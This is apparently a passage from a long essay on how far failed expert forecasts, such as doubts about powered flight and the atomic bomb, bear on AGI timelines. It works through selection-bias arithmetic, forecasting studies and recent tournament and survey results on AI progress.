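According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news, people dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights partly because important scientists, above all Newcomb, had explained why such flights were impossible. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his sentence as a blunder. The Wrights made disbelief easier by hiding their machine. They stopped flying from October 1905 until May 1908 because they wanted a buyer before they let anyone study it.

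### What people expected of the bomb

The difficulty with using the atomic bomb as a case is that it was developed in secret. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses the surprise of the Hiroshima headlines as a model for AGI, which he thinks has a significant probability of arriving with little sign outside the project that builds it.

Aird objected that governments developed the bomb in wartime secrecy, whereas private laboratories led AI research and were, if anything, "worryingly open". He also argued that more people knew of atomic weapons, or expected them, than the essay suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and Soviet leaders knew of the German and American ones. Aird had no evidence about what everyone else would have assumed. He conceded that most people on the Manhattan Project, the American programme, did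 not know its purpose, and that Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president. A commenter pointed out that Truman had been vice president for less than three months, which makes his ignorance a little less surprising.

Badash and colleagues supply much of the evidence that Aird lacked, at least for 1939. News of fission reached the front page of the Washington *Evening Star* on 28 January, and the magazine *Science News Letter* linked it to explosives two weeks later. At a meeting of physicists in Washington at the end of April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. In May, a *New York Times* reporter described a tiny amount of it wiping out New York. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote that there was no secret, since every large laboratory would get the same results. Badash and colleagues conclude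 that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

Although a bomb was conceivable, most of the physicists thought that if anyone made one, it would be the next generation. Bohr told colleagues in April 1939 that it was preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235, and that making a bomb "would take the entire efforts of a country". In Britain, the physicist George Thomson thought a power source had an even chance of working and an explosive a much smaller one. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought that nobody could make a bomb. Bohr's remark looks better in hindsight than Tizard's. Bohr was wrong to think that no country would take on the task, but he was right about its size, since the United States had to spend two billion dollars and build an industry.

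Expert opinion changed because of a calculation that Frisch and his host at Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls, made in the spring of 1940. They found that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, when physicists had been thinking in tons. Their result revived the British work and encouraged the faltering American project, but they did not publish it. At about the same time, American physicists' agreement to withhold their papers took effect. Secrecy therefore explains why outsiders still thought the bomb was distant after the best-informed physicists had changed their minds, but not why most experts thought so in 1939, when they were still publishing freely.

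A few outsiders worked it out anyway. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. In 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story that described a uranium-235 bomb accurately enough for security officers to investigate, though its author had used published material. By contrast, the American physicist Richard Fowler later told Badash and colleagues that he had not known weapons of mass destruction were possible, even though he had stated on a wartime form that he would not work on them.

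The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from experts. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists, most of whom had worked on uranium, in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German programme, at first refused to believe the news. He had known for years that a bomb was possible in principle, but he was surprised that the Americans had already made one. Aird's second objection therefore refutes the idea that atomic weapons were unforeseen, but it does little to refute the claim that outsiders could not tell when they would arrive.

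### Is AI research open?

Aird's first objection depends on how open AI research is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances for the research group AI Impacts, replied that AI research was only "kinda" open, since OpenAI had recently begun to close. He thought this mattered less than whether research would be open when the decisive advances came. He expected it to be closed by then, so only insiders would have warning unless there were leaks or spies. But he thought that if progress was gradual enough, outsiders could extrapolate the trend and would not be surprised by what the secret projects produced.

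Aird accepted most of this, but argued that if laboratories become secretive only once the major advances begin, outsiders may still see the beginning, and the comparison with the bomb would apply only after that.

Kokotajlo's expectation has held up better than Aird's premise. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Leading American laboratories have mostly done the same in 2025 and 2026. They publish long reports on performance and safety tests, but not enough for anyone else to reproduce the models. Exceptions include the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released its R1 model for anyone to download and described much of the training method. The laboratories also know of results before the public can check them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental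 model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said that it would not release a model that capable for many months.

Even so, this secrecy differs from the Manhattan Project's. A physicist outside the project in 1944 had nothing to test, whereas AI companies sell most of their models to the public. Outsiders can measure how much better each model is than the last, even if they cannot see how the company built it. That gives them the sort of trend Kokotajlo had in mind. They would lose it if a laboratory stopped releasing its best systems and used them only internally, for instance to speed up its own research. The comparison with Hiroshima would be closest in that situation.

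## What four chosen cases can show about experts and AI timelines

Even if all four stories were clear examples of experts misjudging a technology, it would matter how they were chosen. In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird describes the evidence as people looking for experts' mistakes and finding four. He thinks this is almost as likely if experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. If so, the four cases are almost no help in judging which figure is closer to the truth.

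### The arithmetic of searching for failures

Suppose that experts have made 1,000 technology forecasts, that each is right or wrong independently of the others, and that a searcher finds every failure. If experts are right 99% of the time, there will be about ten failures, and the probability of at least four is

1 − P(three or fewer failures) ≈ 0.99.

If experts are right only 1% of the time, there will be about 990 failures, and the probability of at least four is practically 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01, so the searcher learns almost nothing about how often experts are right by finding four failures.

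It would be very different if someone had drawn four forecasts at random and all four had failed. The likelihood ratio would then be

0.99⁴ / 0.01⁴ = 99⁴ ≈ 96 million.

Aird's argument depends on the search being thorough. If the searcher came across only one failure in ten, finding four would be surprising in a world of reliable experts, and the ratio would rise to about 53. But people have collected and repeated embarrassing predictions for generations, so four are easy to find.

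Daniel Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked anecdotes can be good evidence if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, he argued, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, there is at least a 2% chance that another important advance will catch almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might even be among the twenty most important.

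The same calculation supports him up to a point. With 100 forecasts instead of 1,000, the probability of four or more failures is 0.018 if experts are right 99% of the time and 0.99 if they are right 90% of the time. The ratio is about 54, which is substantial evidence against 99% accuracy but not against 90%. But three of the four cases concern atomic energy. If they count as one failure, the pool contains two failures, as in Kokotajlo's own example, and the ratio falls to about 4.

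Aird said he would have put this point in the post if he had thought of it. He added that it concerns the most important technologies, which Ord and Yudkowsky mainly care about, though they sometimes write as if they meant technology forecasts in general. Kokotajlo's 2% is also a rate among technologies that did arrive, so it does not give the chance that a particular denial is wrong. It is still high enough for Ord, who only needs the chance of a surprise to be too large to bet our lives against.

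### Small samples and excuses

Another commenter thought that Aird was too dismissive of small samples. The commenter used an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, in which someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. For the commenter, finding even a few confident statements that a technology was very far off, when it was months away, had similarly ruled out many theories about experts. Aird agreed about small samples and rewrote part of the post to put more emphasis on how people had picked the cases. The jelly baby example assumes that the person picks one at random. If they had looked for the heaviest one, its weight would be a poor guide to the others.

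A third commenter objected to the way Aird had found an excuse for each forecast, such as Fermi's poor choice of words or the doubtful source for Wilbur Wright's remark. The commenter doubted that these flaws were any worse than those of the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and thought there were too many ways to dismiss a failed prediction as not serious. Aird said this had improved his thinking a little, but that it would be a good criticism only of someone who claimed the cases were no evidence at all. He thought the cases were clearer evidence about particular conditions, such as secret research or an expert with a reason to hide an opinion. He conceded that we often can't tell whether such conditions hold, so the flaws might not matter much in practice.

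The commenter was right about the danger. A critic who discounts failed forecasts because they were vague or badly sourced has to apply the same standard to successful ones, and nobody in the discussion had a list of successful forecasts to check.

Aird also speculated that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell might have used the same murky cases because clear ones are hard to find. He called the overlap weak evidence of this, and guessed that the writers had influenced one another. If they had, the overlap wouldn't show that clear cases are rare. There are clearer cases even for flight, such as Simon Newcomb's published argument against it. Some recent forecasts about AI are clearer still, because they give dates and probabilities.

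### Studies that count successes as well

Kokotajlo suggested taking a less biased sample, the technological advances that AI Impacts had selected because they broke sharply with earlier trends, and checking how many had surprised people at the time. Aird liked the idea but expected it to be difficult, because Luke Muehlhauser had already tried something similar.

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and found only a few, all with serious flaws. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were,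 so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

The best-designed research mostly covers much shorter periods. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran forecasting tournaments on world events, with most questions closing within six months. According to Muehlhauser's footnotes, ordinary participants forecasting about a year ahead did no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters, the small group with the best records, did much better than chance, and about as well a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests that some people's accuracy declines slowly as they forecast further ahead, but forecasting world events a year ahead is very different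 from predicting a new technology decades ahead.

Two of the flawed studies seem to contradict each other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts succeeded 38–39% of the time for horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% of the time for longer ones. These figures come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), whose own result was far better. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87,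 and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as a success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the time horizon from the predicted year, so a forecast made twenty years ahead could be off by six years at most. Kott and Perconti only required the technology to exist by 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years early. The two collections also cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Yudkowsky's distinction between foreseeing a technology and knowing when it will arrive.

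Neither result measures how often experts' denials fail. Most of the statements that Kott and Perconti scored predict that something will exist. Some are denials, including one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, but another statement predicts that an airborne laser could destroy aircraft, so one of the two was bound to do well. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count the technologies that everyone had failed to predict. They call that last omission perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others, and Ord and Yudkowsky worry about exactly such surprises.

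Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did look for surprises. He checked the forty "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine *Technology Review* picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had annual sales above $10 billion about a decade later, and fourteen had less than $100 million. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked, including smartphones and cloud computing, had also passed $10 billion. So the editors were too hopeful about most of their choices and missed several larger successes. But Funk collected the missed technologies from the business press without aiming for a complete list, and leaving a technology off a list of ten doesn't mean the editors thought it was impossible.

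Experts have also badly overestimated technological progress. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Eight judges later rated about 45% of them as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) lists human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the failures. Kahn and Wiener gave no exact probabilities, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 a higher probability than that, and so were hugely overconfident.

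In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These anecdotes are also selected, and someone could use them to argue that experts always expect technology too soon.

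### The scored record on AI

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this trouble, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 questions concerned AI tests, and both the superforecasters and the specialists had given low probabilities to what happened.

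| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave 24.6%. The four misses should not count as separate failures, since anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would have missed all four. But nobody picked the questions afterwards to embarrass the forecasters, so these misses are better evidence than the story about Fermi.

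The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The specialists' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Many other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so a low probability was usually a good answer. The forecasters therefore underestimated AI in particular and were not biased against new technology in general.

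Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual's. This is a reason to ask many experts instead of the most eminent one, though in this case the median forecaster underestimated AI too.

Forecasts of AI over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were twenty points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on a programming test. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which was $30.4 billion.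 Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not sceptics as a group.

### Current timelines

Forecasts of AGI itself remain very spread out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers that the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave in April and May. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

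The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. It is easy to misread these years as even odds, but they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. An expert who held all the median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at

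0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

One of the experts' shorter-term forecasts nearly came true while the survey was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

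Individual forecasters have also changed their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* collects such changes. In it, people moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025, and everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Nobody should put much trust in a forecast of a particular year when a year's news can move it in either direction.

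### From failed forecasts to a date for AGI

The anecdotes do weaken the argument that AGI must be distant because experts say so. Suppose someone would otherwise give a 20% chance of AGI within ten years (odds of 1 to 4), and believes experts are ten times as likely to say "not for decades" when AGI is far off as when it is near. When she hears them say it, she should lower her odds to 1 to 40, or about 2%. If she then concludes from the history of flight and atomic energy that experts say it just as readily in both situations, she should no longer count their denial as evidence and should go back to 20%.

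She has no reason to go above 20% unless experts deny a technology more often when it is near than when it is far, and nobody in this debate claims that they usually do. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of past technologies were those who said a technology could arrive tomorrow or take decades, whether it was a day or decades away. The same doubt applies to experts who say that AGI is coming soon, as Simon did. Showing that AGI is near requires evidence about AI, such as the pace of improvement on hard tasks.

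The scored forecasts are evidence of that kind, but they concern benchmarks, which leave out much of what a job involves. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. Someone can therefore predict benchmark scores correctly and still expect AGI to take decades. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

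The errors still matter to some forecasters. Anyone who reached a late date for AGI by assuming slow progress on tests like MATH should now choose an earlier one, because that assumption was wrong. Those who never thought the tests important have less reason to change. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more.

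The 2022 tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the specialists' favour. If he doesn't, the ratio will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, so that outcome may do little to show which group understood AI better.
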